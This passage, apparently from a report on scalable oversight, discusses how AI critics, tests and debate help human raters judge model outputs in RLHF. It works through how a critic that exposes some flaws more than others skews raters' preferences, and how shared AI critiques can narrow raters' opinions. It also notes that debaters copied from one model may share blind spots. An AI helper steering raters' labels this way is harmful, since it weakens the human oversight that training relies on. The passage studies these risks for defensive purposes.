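When an output is degraded or cut off, the simpler remedy is usually to show raters the sharper video or the rest of the answer, if it exists. An AI description of the sharper video would add another source of error for little benefit. Help is more useful when raters can see the full output but still can't judge it, or when the relevant material is too long to read.

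These methods can also be combined. A critique could identify a suspicious line in a program, and a test could then show what happens when the line runs. The rater wouldn't have to trust the critic as much, because the test provides separate evidence.

### When the helper chooses what raters see

Help that makes raters better at finding flaws can still bias their preferences if it reveals some kinds of flaw more than others. Suppose two programs are equally bad, one because of a security hole and the other because of a bug that corrupts saved files. Without help, raters find each flaw 30% of the time. A critic raises this to 80% for the security hole but leaves it at 30% for the file bug. If raters choose the other program when they find a flaw in only one, and otherwise flip a coin, the critic raises the file-corrupting program's win rate from 50% to 75%.

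If a critic catches security holes but misses bugs that corrupt files, every rater who uses it shares this bias, and a system trained on their labels would learn to avoid security holes but tolerate corrupted files. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones that make RLHF worse. Their critic, CriticGPT, learned mostly from bugs that people had inserted, which differ from the mistakes AI systems naturally make, so it could have such blind spots.

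*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) gives a small example of how a shared critique might narrow opinions. Four people who read the same AI-written critique of a research paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had rated it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Each group had only four people, so the difference could be due to chance. Using several AI critics may not restore much variety, since the study of scientific reviews also found that AI reviews overlapped with one another much more than human reviews did.

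Debate reduces the helper's control over what the judge sees, because an opponent can quote what the helper leaves out. It doesn't help with evidence that both helpers miss or that neither can explain. If both are copies of the same model, they may well miss the same things.

A project can limit the damage by giving raters evidence rather than verdicts, and by examining both outputs equally thoroughly. It could also ask raters for a preference before showing them the help. Jain and colleagues cite research in which making people decide before seeing an AI's advice reduced overreliance. Comparing each rater's first and final labels would also show how often the helper changes raters' minds. A full-view audit could check whether those changes brought the labels closer to the gold labels, as long as the auditors don't rely on the same helper.
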